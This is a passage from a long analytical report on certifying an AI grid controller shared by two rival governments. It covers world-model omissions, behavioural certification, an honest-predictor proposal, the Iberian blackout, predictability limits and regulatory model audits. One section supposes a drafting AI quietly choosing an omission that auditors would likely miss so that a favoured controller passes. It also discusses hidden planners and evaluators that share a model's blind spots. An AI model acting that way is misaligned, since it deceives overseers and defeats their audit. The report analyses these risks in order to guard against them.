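| 0% | 2.6% | 5.0% |
| 2.0% | 3.9% | 7.0% |
| 5.0% | 6.2% | 10.0% |
| 10.1% | 10.1% | 15.1% |

At the higher omission rates, about three out of four omissions led to an unsafe action. The agent still certified an action in every case (a fallback rate of 0.0% throughout), because a world missing from the list cannot block a certificate and the agent's checks can only distinguish between listed worlds. More calibration data would not help, since it only affects α.

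The simulator's lists had only three to six worlds with known safety labels, so the percentages are weak evidence about real systems. The mechanism would be the same on a grid, but nobody knows β there. The low coverage of the language models' open-ended drafts doesn't measure β, but it gives little reason to expect β to be small. Akewar and Ranjan recommend that audits count the unsafe possibilities that a model leaves out, instead of only checking how well its description matches a reference.

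### Certifying the parts that behaviour reveals

An AI system's world model may not have to be right everywhere. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) certify one transition at a time, a transition being a step from one state to another after a given action. They use the goals the AI system chooses to pursue to infer what it expects, without looking inside the system.

Suppose a circuit breaker closes on 77% of commands, and an AI agent can choose which result to aim for in nine attempts. If it knows the breaker well, it will prefer "exactly seven closures" to both "exactly six" and "exactly eight", because seven is the most likely number. This choice reveals that it puts the probability between 0.7 and 0.8. With more attempts the range gets narrower. If the agent always chooses the better goal, the midpoint of the range is off by at most 1/(2(n + 1)) after n attempts.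 If it falls short of the best possible performance by up to a fraction δ, the limit becomes

error ≤ 1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

where P is the true probability. For goals of 100 steps, the researchers report a limit of 0.67%, compared with 5.31% from earlier theory.

A further test of the method used a simulated maze with 625 positions. The agent consistently found near-optimal routes when a key and a door were placed at certified transitions. When a pen and paper were placed at transitions that had failed certification, it behaved erratically and often went in circles.

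The method needs the true probability, or a good estimate of it, to decide which transitions to certify. This is feasible for a circuit breaker that engineers can test, but much less so for a combination of storm, frozen gas wells and confused operators that has never happened. Lu and colleagues also prove that behaviour alone is not enough, because if an agent performs badly on a set of goals, someone can construct a false world model in which the same behaviour looks good. On the grid, the method could therefore confirm that an AI system understands the equipment both states have measured, but most of the dispute would be about what they have not both measured.

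### How much evidence comes from real use

Most of this evidence comes from simulations and short laboratory tests. The survey *Towards Safe World Models*, by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, sorts evidence about learned world models into four levels: whether the predictions are right, whether they lead to safe plans, whether the resulting behaviour is safe, and whether the system stays safe in operation as people monitor and update it. Many studies find failures in predictions or plans, but fewer trace how those failures affect the system's actions and later updates.

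Evidence from long-term operation is sparse. Most relevant studies tested only one detector, one switch to a backup controller or one version of the software. None of the evaluation resources that Wang and colleagues compared used a single definition of danger to measure all of the following: the accuracy of the internal state, the ranking of alternative actions, physical harm, timely intervention and recovery after updates. A grid certificate that had to last for years would need this kind of evidence.

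### A predictor trained to be honest

The experiments so far involve AI systems that make mistakes, but an AI system that drafts a world model might also have its own goals and distort the model to serve them. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system meant to avoid this. It would estimate the probability that a statement is true, given a fixed set of data, and nobody would reward it for what happens after it answers. It would also propose the intermediate facts behind an estimate, such as possible causes, which engineers could use to build a probabilistic world model.

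Its training data would separate facts from claims. A meter reading would be recorded as a fact, but a neighbouring government's statement about its relays would be recorded as "the ministry stated that the relays disconnect at 1,200 amperes". The predictor would then have to estimate whether the statement is true. Two governments that distrust each other need this distinction, but the predictor could assign the ministry's statement a low probability only if other data cast doubt on it.

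The main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

The researchers group all possible predictors by how well they score in training. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

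Bengio and colleagues prove the inequality, but they only argue that R and C are small. They say R should be small because a serious plot would require many coordinated false answers, which few predictors would give by chance, and C should be small because training never rewards such a plot. They also assume that nobody has rigged the data or the predictor's starting assumptions. They specify what the system that separates facts from claims must do but do not provide a finished algorithm for it.

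They discuss several objections:

- A system that wants accurate predictions might try to make the world more predictable. They reply that training uses only fixed data and never selects a predictor for the effects of its answers.
- Training might still produce a hidden planner by accident. They reply that it would have to give a coordinated pattern of wrong answers, which is the rare case that the theorem covers.
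- A published prediction can change what it predicts, as when a blackout warning makes people switch off their heaters. The predictor would treat publication as an action and estimate its effects. If several predictions would each come true once published, separate software that people can inspect would choose among them.
- Most data outside mathematics and science consist of things people have said, so the predictor might not learn to answer questions about facts. Training would make it consider "the claim is true" as one explanation of every claim. The researchers acknowledge that experiments have to show whether this works in other fields.
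- Some claims, such as moral ones, may have no agreed truth value. The data can still record who made them, but the researchers do not promise that the predictor would find the moral truth.
- The system might know things that its answers do not reveal. Making it state its reasons would help, but they concede that it could have beliefs it cannot put into words.
- Exact calculation is impossible and the data are finite. They propose safety margins and no answer when the uncertainty is large.

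An honest predictor could still have an incomplete world model. The guarantee concerns the best conclusions from the available data, and the researchers leave open whether those data cover the relevant dangers well enough. They also exclude honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. If the logs contain no severe ice storm, an honest predictor may give such storms too little weight.

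The theorem is also an imperfect fit for this use because it concerns harms that require many wrong answers or very large errors, but one missing relay may be enough to produce a false safety certificate.

### AI drafts and human experts audit

The obvious compromise is for AI systems to draft the world model and for engineers from both states to audit it. None of these experiments measured how many errors human auditors find. Djaffal and colleagues have designed a human review but have not yet done it. The results suggest which errors would be easy to find. Programs can catch most models that don't run, and a reader who knows the rules can notice that a model has four bid levels instead of two, although checking 101 states takes time. Wrong probabilities are easy to find if someone has measured the true ones.

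Omissions are harder to find. The planned human review sensibly addresses this by having reviewers use only the description of the situation to mark which features a model must include, which are plausible and which it must not include. Each government could write such a list for the grid from its own records of past outages, before its engineers see the AI's draft.

The governments could also test their auditors by secretly deleting 60 known hazards from the draft. If the auditors found all 60, the 3/n rule would put their miss rate below 5% for hazards of that kind. The miss rate could be much higher for hazards that nobody thought to delete.

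These estimates assume that the drafting AI makes its errors without regard to the audit. If a draft has 200 omissions and the auditors find 95% of them, ten remain, and with luck none of those matters. But an AI system trying to get a particular controller passed would need only one omission, and it would choose one the auditors were likely to miss. It might not have to write anything false, since there are often several reasonable ways to formalise a situation and it could pick the one that favours the controller. A proof checker would not catch this, and auditors could hardly tell it from ordinary variation, given that 107 of the 135 game models differed from the reference anyway.

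A second AI system could check the draft, but two systems may share blind spots. All five language models did badly on the same two games, and Wang and colleagues warn that a model and its evaluator can fail together if they share data or internal representations. It would help if each government used its own AI to look for things the real grid can do that the draft does not allow. Engineers could check any example against records or equipment without trusting the AI that found it, but they would have to trust the AI if it reported finding nothing.

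## How well physical, biological and social models predict

Engineers or AI systems drafting a world model can only write down what somebody has worked out about the domain. Engineers can predict the flow on a power line from a few measurements. Biologists often cannot predict what a cell will do when two of its genes change at once, and social scientists can explain only a small part of how a child's life turns out. A sound overapproximation does not need precise predictions, but where predictions are poor, it has to include so many possible outcomes that a verifier can prove very little from it.

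### Europe's common model of its grid

European grid operators already share something close to the model that the two governments would need. The glossary entry *Common Grid Model (CGM)* quotes the legal definition: a data set, agreed between operators, that describes generation, loads and the layout of the network. Operators use it to calculate how much power can safely cross borders. The relevant part of the EU regulation, *Requirements for terms, conditions and methodologies concerning capacity allocation and congestion management* (2020), lays down how they build it:

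1. The owners of power stations and large loads send data to the operator of their area. If they send estimates, these must be as reliable as practicable.
2. Each operator builds an individual model of its own grid for each scenario.
3. The operators merge the individual models into a common one.

*All TSOs’ proposal for a common grid model methodology*, from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, adds deadlines and a quality control for completeness and consistency. Such a control can detect that one country's model shows 800 megawatts leaving across a border line while the neighbour's shows 600 arriving. It is much less likely to detect a wrong figure supplied by a plant owner or an omission shared by both models. The legal definition also omits relay settings and how quickly equipment reacts to a disturbance, which mattered most in Europe's worst blackout for two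 decades.

Grid models work very well on most days, but the record falls short of what the two governments want. Italy lost almost all its power in 2003, as did Spain and Portugal in 2025. That makes three national blackouts in about 22 years among some 25 countries, or roughly 5 per 1,000 country-years. The limit for the shared grid, which also covers much smaller blackouts, is 1 in 1,000.

### The Iberian blackout

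On 28 April 2025, more than 50 million people in Spain and Portugal lost power because the voltage rose too high. Voltage depends on reactive power, which is energy that flows back and forth between the grid and its coils and capacitors without doing useful work. *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) explains that equipment lowers the local voltage when it absorbs reactive power and raises it when it produces reactive power. A heavily loaded line absorbs reactive power, while a lightly loaded one can produce it.

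A panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators published its final report in March 2026. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a set of slides, and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* summarise the sequence:

- **12:03 to 12:22.** Power and voltage oscillated twice, for a few minutes each time. Operators reconnected lines and cut exports to France. This stopped the oscillations, but many lines now carried less power, so the voltage rose.
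- **12:32:00.** Large renewable plants began to reduce their output, by about 500 megawatts in total. Spanish rules had them absorb reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, so they now absorbed less of it and the voltage rose again.
- **12:32:57.** A transformer near Granada disconnected because of high voltage, taking 355 megawatts of generation with it.
- **12:33:16 to 12:33:18.** Another 1,655 megawatts disconnected in several regions. Each loss removed more absorption and pushed the voltage higher for the plants that remained.
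- **12:33:19 to 12:33:24.** Spain and Portugal fell out of step with the rest of Europe, the links to their neighbours opened, and the system collapsed.

The panel found no single cause. Its findings cover all three kinds of error that a world model can contain.

Some parameters were wrong. Many plants had protection settings that differed from the rules. Some disconnected at too low a voltage, and others disconnected immediately instead of waiting for a brief spike to pass. On the shared grid, one misreported relay setting was enough to make a valid proof useless. The errors in Spain didn't require anyone to lie, and several power stations seem to have kept the manufacturer's default settings for voltage support.

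Operators were also watching the wrong voltage. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) reports that standard real-time checks calculate the steady voltage on the transmission network after each possible failure. But the relays that disconnect a plant often measure the voltage on the plant's own side of a transformer. Just before the Granada transformer tripped, the transmission voltage was 417.9 kilovolts, below the upper limits of both Spain (435) and Portugal (420). A proof that the transmission voltage would stay within its limits would still have been correct when the first large disconnection happened.

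The models did not account for the effect of rooftop solar panels. Operators could neither see nor control most systems below one megawatt. Data from two inverter manufacturers later showed that these systems had switched off as the voltage rose, which increased the demand on the rest of the grid.

The written procedures had similar gaps. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) notes that the predefined actions against oscillations made the high voltage worse. The automatic defence plans worked as designed, but their designers had mainly worried about a shortage of generation, which makes the frequency fall. The plans therefore disconnected customers, which can push an already high voltage higher, as EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) warns. Researchers had also worried mostly about low voltage. *The overvoltage-driven blackout of the Iberian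 Peninsula on 28th April 2025* (Rouco Rodríguez, Echavarren Cerezo and Lobato Miguélez, 2026) points out that the scientific literature widely discusses the collapse it can cause.

If the two governments had written their grid model in early 2025, they would probably have based it on the same literature and procedures. Reconnecting lines would only help in that model, so their verifier could have certified a controller that reconnects lines whenever the grid oscillates. A runtime monitor would have had little time to correct the mistake. The grid lost synchronism 22 seconds after the Granada trip, and the panel concluded that manual voltage control was too slow for the last 38 seconds before the collapse.

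### Reconstructing what happened

Validation depends on records, and the records of this event are incomplete even though investigators had almost a year to fill the gaps. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes the panel's caveats. The panel could not establish why some generators tripped before the blackout, because the owners said they had no fault recordings. Many clocks did not agree closely enough to put events in order, and the list of disconnections may be incomplete. Negotiations over data also delayed the work, even though the companies were in friendly countries and had a legal duty to cooperate. If a rival state said it had no recording, the other government would have to wonder whether that was true.

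The companies involved also stressed different causes. The Spanish grid operator said in its report that some power stations had not provided the voltage control required of them. In a review paid for by the electricity companies Iberdrola and Endesa, EPRI pointed to more than a hundred manual switching actions that affected voltage that morning, and noted that such rapid switching can outpace the software that checks its effects. The panel's account includes weaknesses on both sides. If parties within one country stress different faults in a model, an international auditor should expect states to differ in the same way.

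### Can a grid model be both sound and useful?

Albustami and Taha's work suggests that a sound overapproximation is attainable for the mechanism behind this blackout. For each possible disturbance, their method calculates how high the voltage could go at every relay before slow controls respond. It certifies a plant only if the result stays below the relay's setting. They tested the method on 185 disturbances across four standard test grids and compared the results with detailed simulations. The method flagged all 55 disturbances that made further plants trip within a second in the simulations. It correctly certified 122 others as safe over that period and raised false alarms for only five harmless disturbances.

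But the certificates need very accurate data. With small measurement errors, the method still certified 93 disturbances on the three larger grids. When the relay settings were also uncertain by 1% of normal voltage (4 kilovolts on a 400-kilovolt line), it certified only one. With measurements from the transmission network alone, there was too little data to conclude anything about 98% of the plants. Two rival states would have to give each other relay settings accurate to better than 1%, and each might hesitate because an attacker could use the same figures to see which plants trip first.

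The results come from simulations, and the researchers knew from the blackout which danger to look for. The guarantee also covers only a short time. In one case that the method had certified for two seconds, all four plants tripped between 2.4 and 2.9 seconds after the disturbance.

Sound and useful models of the shared grid therefore look attainable for particular mechanisms that engineers understand and measure. Guaranteeing "no large blackout" would require a complete list of such mechanisms, and before April 2025 a cascade of this kind had never blacked out a European country. The gaps the panel found can be closed with solutions that ENTSO-E describes as already technically feasible. These include automatic control of voltage equipment, checks of protection settings, and shared models of how the grid behaves from second to second.

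### Ruling out infection

The best-known proposal for a sound model in biology is in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Nora Ammann, who directs ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme. Critics had argued that nobody can tell whether a virus is dangerous without simulating a whole human body in molecular detail. Ammann replies that predicting how often a patient will cough would require such a simulation, but guaranteeing that the virus cannot infect anyone would not.

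The check tests a necessary condition for infection instead of relying on that prediction. A virus that cannot enter a human cell cannot infect it, whatever else happens in the body.

For the argument to work, the check on each pair must be sound. On the related problem of predicting the shapes of single proteins, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 achieved a median score of about 92 out of 100 in a blind test in 2020. That score measures typical accuracy, but a proof needs a limit on the error for every pair, including pairs with proteins unlike any that researchers have measured.

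A check that covers many pairs of proteins will reject almost every harmless virus unless it rarely raises false alarms. Suppose a virus has 10 proteins and human cells have 3,000 kinds of surface protein, making 30,000 pairs to check. If the check wrongly flags one harmless pair in 1,000, a harmless virus will trigger about 30 false alarms, and almost no virus will pass. To let 90% of harmless viruses through, the check could wrongly flag only about one harmless pair in 300,000, assuming that errors are independent, and it would still have to catch every dangerous pair.

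A more basic objection is that harm can arise by a pathway that nobody listed. The proof covers only one route to one kind of harm, so a virus that kills wheat would pass. Anyone can add crops to the specification once they think of them, but no calculation shows that the list is complete. Similarly, engineers can prove that a program behaves as intended, but they can't prove that its ordinary messages will never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's server without a model of that server.

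The narrower proof about a DNA synthesis machine looks attainable. In Steve Omohundro's version, a biosafety board lists the permitted sequences and the machine provably makes nothing else. The board makes the biological judgement, so two states would have to agree on the list rather than on a model of the human body.

### Predicting what a cell will do

In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (*Nature Methods*, 2025), Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders tested how well seven deep-learning models, including five large ones trained on data from many cells, predict the effects of changing a gene's activity. One test used an experiment in which researchers had increased the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes in human cells, then measured the activity of thousands of others. The models were trained on all the single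 changes and half of the pairs, and had to predict the effects of the other half.

The simple baseline added up the separate effects on a logarithmic scale. If activating gene A doubles the activity of gene C, and activating gene B triples it, the baseline predicts that activating both will multiply it by six. Every deep-learning model had a larger error than this baseline. When the models had to predict the effect of changing a gene that was not changed in their training data, none was consistently more accurate than a simple linear model, or even than predicting the average effect of the other changes.

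The additive rule cannot predict interactions, where two changes together do something that their separate effects do not suggest. The deep-learning models were supposed to predict interactions, but they were no better at finding them than a rule that predicts no change at all. They were rarely correct when two changes reinforced each other. These cases matter most for safety. Spain's operators also knew what reconnecting a line does and how a solar plant responds to voltage, but they had not foreseen the combination.

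Later work disputes how bad the models are. *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* (Miller et al., 2025) argues that common measures of error favour the simple rules. Most genes hardly react to most changes, so a model that always predicts the average scores well without using any information about the particular change. Deep-learning models score higher than such averages on measures that give more weight to the genes that do react. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, also reported better results in 2025 with a model called State, trained on data from more than 100 million altered cells.

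The models can already help biologists choose experiments, and they may well keep improving quickly. But researchers still disagree about whether they predict better than an average does, and a proof needs something much stronger, a limit that holds in the worst case. A sound overapproximation of a living cell is easy to write if it allows almost any reaction, but a useful one looks out of reach for now, except for narrow properties such as a machine making only what is on a list.

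### Predicting people

The most careful measurement of how well anyone can predict individual lives is the Fragile Families Challenge. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, gave 160 teams data on more than 4,000 American families, with almost 13,000 variables collected from a child's birth to age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades, the family's material hardship and whether it had been evicted. The organisers scored predictions on families whose outcomes the teams had not seen:

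R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared errors when predicting the average for everyone)

A score of 1 means the predictions were perfect, and 0 means they were no better than predicting the average. The best models scored about 0.2 for hardship and grades and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes, only slightly better than a simple model with four variables. The teams' predictions were also closer to each other than to the actual outcomes, so agreement between teams was poor evidence that they were right.

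An R² of 0.2 means the typical error is only about 11% smaller, because the square root of 0.8 is about 0.89. A range wide enough to contain nearly all the real outcomes would shrink by about the same amount, so it could be a sound overapproximation but would be almost as wide as one that ignored all 13,000 variables.

Social scientists also disagree about what has already happened. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis reveals a hidden universe of uncertainty*, Breznau and colleagues (2022) gave 73 teams the same survey data and asked them whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. Of the teams' roughly 1,250 statistical estimates, about 25% showed a clear negative effect, 17% a clear positive one, and 58% no clear effect. The organisers recorded each team's decisions, which explained very little of the variation.

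Some of the disagreement may be political. Borjas and Breznau (2024) reanalysed the experiment in *Ideological Bias in Estimates of the Impact of Immigration* and found that teams whose members favoured immigration tended to report more positive effects, and teams that opposed it more negative ones. Critics of the original study have argued that the question was vague enough to allow several reasonable answers, which would make the spread less alarming. A treaty would face the same problem, because the question "how would operators react to an order from the other capital?" is at least as vague, and the two teams answering it would have much stronger loyalties.

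### Simulating people with AI

Language models can now also be used to predict behaviour, and they do well with groups. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to simulate the participants in 70 American survey experiments. The predicted effects correlated with the measured ones at 0.85, although GPT-4 tended to overestimate the size of the effects.

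How well models predict individuals' responses varies with the test. *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park et al., 2024) interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model, which answered survey questions in each person's place. The model matched their answers 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (Peng et al., 2025) found a weaker match when it compared people with simulated copies on 164 outcomes in 19 new studies. The average correlation was about 0.2, which means that a linear prediction from the copies' answers would explain about 4% of the variance in the people's answers. The copies also varied less than the people did.

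The lack of variation is a particular problem for safety. If every operator in a simulated control room behaves typically, the simulation leaves out the one who panics. All of these studies also asked volunteers to answer questions or make low-stakes choices, so they provide no evidence about how people behave in an emergency under political pressure.

### Operators who may do anything

Nobody can predict such people well, so Dalrymple and colleagues would treat them as nondeterministic. For the shared grid, this means modelling each operator as an opponent who always makes the worst permitted choice, and the difficulty is deciding which choices to permit.

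| What the model lets operators do | Does it cover the real operators? | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Open any switch at any time | Yes | Someone could disconnect every power station at once, so no controller passes |
| Make at most five switching actions an hour | No | A controller may pass, but the proof does not cover a busy morning |
| Make only those combinations that locked hardware allows | Yes, as long as the locks work | A controller may pass, but operators lose some of their power to override it |

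The first version is sound but forbids almost everything. The verifier would reject the new controller, the human routine it replaces, and a controller that never acts. The second version is less generous than it sounds, because Spanish operators made more than a hundred switching actions in one morning, for reasons they considered good at the time.

The third version changes the grid to fit the model. This is probably the best engineering solution, and railways have long used interlocking to stop signallers from setting conflicting routes. However, each government wants operators to be able to override a controller it does not trust. The more they can override, the weaker the proof becomes, but a lock that passes verification could stop an operator from preventing a blackout that the model does not cover.

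Large groups of people are easier to predict than small ones. If a million households each have an independent 10% chance of switching on a kettle in the next few minutes, about 100,000 will do so, and that figure will rarely be off by more than 1%. A narrow predicted range for demand can therefore be nearly sound. The range fails when something, such as a blackout warning, makes everyone act together. Averaging doesn't help predict what six people on shift in a control room will do.

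### What the proponents exclude

Ammann accepts much of this, and considers the approach suited to domains that scientists understand well and that chaotic dynamics do not dominate. The essay lists electricity grids and supply chains as good fits. It excludes safe chatbots, because natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety formally. Ammann also considers the approach less suitable where outcomes depend on individual people's choices and those choices do not average out over large numbers.

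One reader asked how anyone could produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology, which a guarantee against manipulation would seem to need. Another reader suggested an answer based on an idea in the essay. If an AI system must prove that its solution is the only correct one, it can only give that solution or decline to answer, so it conveys at most one bit of information. The model of the human user could then be very crude, assuming only that nobody can be manipulated with fewer than some number N of such bits. The same reader admitted that nobody knows a good value for N, and that an AI system might convey more through how long it takes to answer. The rule would also exclude most of what people want from AI, since few useful questions have exactly one correct answer.

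ARIA's programme thesis of May 2026 proposes starting with cybersecurity and moving on to physical systems, such as energy networks, as the tools mature. For scientific models of the climate, epidemics or the economy, it suggests that verification may have to aim for consistency rather than correctness. This aim is realistic and could expose contradictions in models that governments already use. But a consistent model of an epidemic can still be wrong about how people will behave, so a proof based on it would not establish an upper limit on deaths.

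A critic in the same discussion complained that advocates cite well-understood, closed domains when defending the approach's feasibility, but advanced AI in general when arguing for its importance. The complaint is fair for some of the literature but less so for Ammann, who says openly that the approach is not a general solution and hopes that many narrow applications will add up to a large benefit. Some narrow applications are also less closed than they look. The shared grid is on the list of good fits because of its lines and generators, but whether it keeps running under strain may depend on decisions by a few operators in two control rooms.

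## How regulators and scientific bodies build, audit and accept models

Regulators often rely on models that nobody has proved sound. A company can use one to argue that an implant will not crack, and a bank can use one to calculate how much money it needs to hold against losses. Much depends on who does each of four jobs:

- Building a model means writing its equations and choosing its numbers.
- Testing means comparing the model with evidence and looking for faults.
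- Accepting is a formal decision to rely on the model for a stated purpose.
- Revising means changing the model when the world or the evidence changes, and deciding whether the earlier acceptance still holds.

| Field | Builds | Tests | Accepts | Revises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical devices | The manufacturer | The manufacturer, under a plan it can first discuss with the regulator | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for one device and one use | The manufacturer |
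| Nuclear safety codes | National laboratories and companies | Teams from many countries, on shared experiments | Each country's regulator | The code's developers |
| Bank loans, where banks use their own models | The bank | The bank, then its supervisor | The supervisor | The bank, after yearly checks or on the supervisor's orders |
| US bank stress tests | The Federal Reserve | The Federal Reserve, with public comments | The Federal Reserve | The Federal Reserve |
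| Climate | National research centres | The centres and outside researchers, on shared simulations | Nobody accepts a single model; an international panel assesses them together | The centres |

The builder often does much of the testing, as Boeing did with its assumption about how fast 737 MAX pilots would react. But in the first four fields, one authority in each country makes the final decision. The two governments that share a grid have no such authority above them.

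### Matching the evidence to the risk

In 2018 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published V&V 40, a standard for judging computer models of medical devices. The FDA extended it in *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023). Under both, the evidence a model needs depends on what people will use it for.

Two ratings determine this. Influence is the weight the model has in a decision compared with other evidence, and consequence is the harm that a wrong decision could do. A model that supplements animal tests may have low influence, while one that replaces them has high influence. Neither rating measures how good the model is. Pathmanathan (2024), an FDA scientist, breaks the method into nine steps, which the two governments could apply to their controller as follows:

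1. State the question. It has to be about the real world, and "Is the grid safe?" is too broad. The governments could ask whether the yearly probability of a large blackout stays below 1 in 1,000 while version 1 of the controller runs the grid.
2. State the context of use, meaning what the model will do and what other evidence will help answer the question. Here the verifier would use the model to calculate an upper limit on the risk, for lines loaded up to 85% of their rating. The governments would also consider a one-year trial in one region.
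3. Rate influence and consequence. One year of trial can't support a claim of 1 in 1,000, so almost all the weight falls on the model. A large blackout can kill people. Both ratings are high.
4. Choose the kinds of evidence. The FDA recommends evidence that the software solves the equations correctly, an estimate of the numerical error, and evidence that the model reproduces real behaviour. For the grid, the last could come from recorded disturbances and from switching off power stations on purpose.
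5. Set a level of rigour for each kind. Inspectors could accept the owners' word for relay settings, check a few relays, or check a large random sample. The high ratings call for the large sample. If 300 relays all turned out to be set as reported, the 3/n rule would put the share of wrong settings below 1%, but on a grid with 20,000 relays that could still be almost 200 relays.
6. Explain in advance why this evidence would be enough. The FDA encourages companies to bring it the plan at this point. If both governments signed the plan before seeing any results, neither could easily relax a standard later.
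7. Carry out the plan.
8. Judge whether the evidence is good enough. If a test missed its target, the developer may still argue that the model is adequate.
9. Write a report on the model's credibility, including its limitations.

The method would make the two governments state exactly where they disagree, but it would not settle the disagreement in step 8. In an FDA webinar (2024) on the guidance, the agency's Brent Craven explained that V&V 40 does not score a model's final credibility numerically, and that "it's often a justification". Relying on a justification works for implants because the FDA decides whether it is convincing.

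A participant in the same webinar asked whether a company could get a device in the highest risk class approved on models alone. Finn Donaldson, also of the FDA, said this was possible in theory but would be quite challenging in practice, because the models' influence would be at its maximum. A grid certificate would face much the same difficulty. The governments could lower the model's influence by limiting the controller to advising the operators, who would also use their own instruments. But people were too slow to stop the Iberian blackout, so this would give up some of the controller's main benefits.

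### A common method across countries

Drug regulators have agreed internationally on a similar method. In January, the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where regulators and industry negotiate common technical rules, adopted *General Principles for Model-Informed Drug Development* (2026). The European Medicines Agency adopted it the same month, and the FDA's *M15 General Principles for Model-Informed Drug Development* (2026) followed in June. China's drug regulator is an ICH member too, so governments that are rivals in other fields took part in the same process.

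The drug regulators agreed on how to examine a model, which is much easier than agreeing that a particular model is right. Each regulator still makes its own decision about each drug, and the FDA's version of the agreement is not legally binding. If two regulators disagree, a drug can be available in one country and not the other, but countries that share a power grid cannot apply separate decisions to it.

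Models that learn from data are harder to fit into these rules. The FDA's guidance on devices leaves out stand-alone machine-learning models, while the ICH text covers them. The FDA's separate draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*, includes a section on keeping an AI model credible after it enters use. The FDA can also approve certain future changes to AI-enabled devices in advance. The two governments would probably need something similar, because crews change relay settings all the time. They could agree to allow changes within the range the proof already covers and to suspend the certificate after any change outside it.

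### Predicting an experiment before seeing it

Nuclear engineers use programs called safety codes to calculate what would happen in a reactor if, for example, a cooling pipe broke. To check these calculations without breaking a pipe in a working reactor, laboratories build smaller copies of the cooling system, usually with electric heaters in place of nuclear fuel, and break pipes in those.

For decades, the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency has organised exercises based on such experiments, called International Standard Problems. The organisers describe the facility and the starting conditions, and each team calculates how temperatures and pressures will change. In a blind exercise, the teams submit their predictions before they see the measurements. In an open exercise, they already know the results, which helps them find mistakes but also lets them adjust the model until it fits. Karwat (2000)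 reviewed the first 43 exercises and recorded the scale of the facility, the main measurement uncertainties and the findings for each.

For the fiftieth exercise, a South Korean laboratory simulated a break in a pipe that delivers emergency cooling water to a reactor. Choi, Baek and colleagues describe a blind phase followed by an open one, in which 11 organisations submitted 16 calculations made with seven leading codes from the United States, Russia, France, Germany, Finland and South Korea. No country had to accept another's code, but each could see how well the others predicted the same measurements. The International Atomic Energy Agency (2022) runs similar exercises among its member states.

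The spread between teams comes from differences in the codes' physics and from what engineers call the user effect. Even teams that run the same version of the same code on the same problem get different results, because users have to divide the reactor into cells, choose among the code's options and decide how to represent awkward parts, and the instructions do not settle all of these choices. In *Good Practices for User Effect Reduction* (1998), Ashley, El-Shanawany and colleagues note that the agency's work had identified the problem by 1991 and recommend practices to reduce it.

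Adding error bars does not remove the user effect, because a second one arises when teams estimate the uncertainty in their results, as Kovtonyuk describes in a doctoral thesis. In one programme that ran from 2004 to 2010, teams had to describe their methods for estimating uncertainty before applying them to an old experiment and then to a full-size plant. The widths of their error ranges varied a great deal, largely because the teams assumed different uncertainties for the inputs.

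A certificate would refer to one exact model, so the user effect would appear earlier, while engineers were writing the model. Two teams could start from the same equations and equipment list and still produce different grid models, one in which a controller passes and another in which it fails. The governments would therefore have to agree on the input files and modelling choices as well as the equations.

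The two governments could copy the blind exercises quite cheaply. Before the operators switched off a power station at an agreed time, each government's engineers would lodge a sealed prediction of how the grid's frequency and voltage would respond. A state could not easily explain away a bad prediction made in advance. However, a good prediction would not show that a state had shared all its data, because it might know something about its own half of the grid that the other state did not.

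The main limit is scale. The South Korean facility has about 1/288 of the reactor's volume, so engineers have to argue that what happens in it would also happen in the reactor. Grid operators can switch off one power station to test a model, but they will not cause a cascading failure across two countries.

### German banks and their own risk models

Unlike the teams in these exercises, banks have a great deal to gain from a particular answer. Regulators require banks to hold more capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses, against riskier loans. Capital is expensive, so a bank saves money whenever its loans look safer.

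The international Basel II rules, introduced in 2007, let large banks use their own models to estimate how likely each borrower was to default within a year, and these estimates helped determine how much capital the banks had to hold. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) studies what happened in Germany. Of 1,603 banks, 45 chose to use their own models, and they accounted for about half of the loans.

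Before these banks could use a model to calculate their required capital, they had to show that they had used it internally for at least three years, and the supervisor had to examine and approve it. Supervisors approved models for one group of loans at a time, over several years. During that time, a bank reported estimates for both approved and unapproved groups, but only the estimates for approved groups affected its required capital.

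This allowed an unusually clean comparison. Suppose a machine-tool company borrows from two banks, and each estimates the probability that the company will default within a year. The supervisor has approved the first bank's model for the group of loans that includes this one, so a lower estimate reduces the capital that bank must hold. The second bank's model for such loans is still awaiting approval, so a lower estimate does not reduce its capital requirement.

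For the same company in the same year, banks' estimates of default rates were 22 to 29% lower when they affected the required capital. This lowered the requirement for a typical borrower by 12.5 to 17.5%. The gap between the estimates and actual default rates was larger. If the rules had used actual rates instead, the loans under approved models would have needed €34.7 billion more capital, an increase of 76%.

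Several findings suggest that incentives were responsible:

- The understatement was greatest for borrowers with low estimated risk, where a small reduction saves the most capital. It was also greater at banks that were short of capital.
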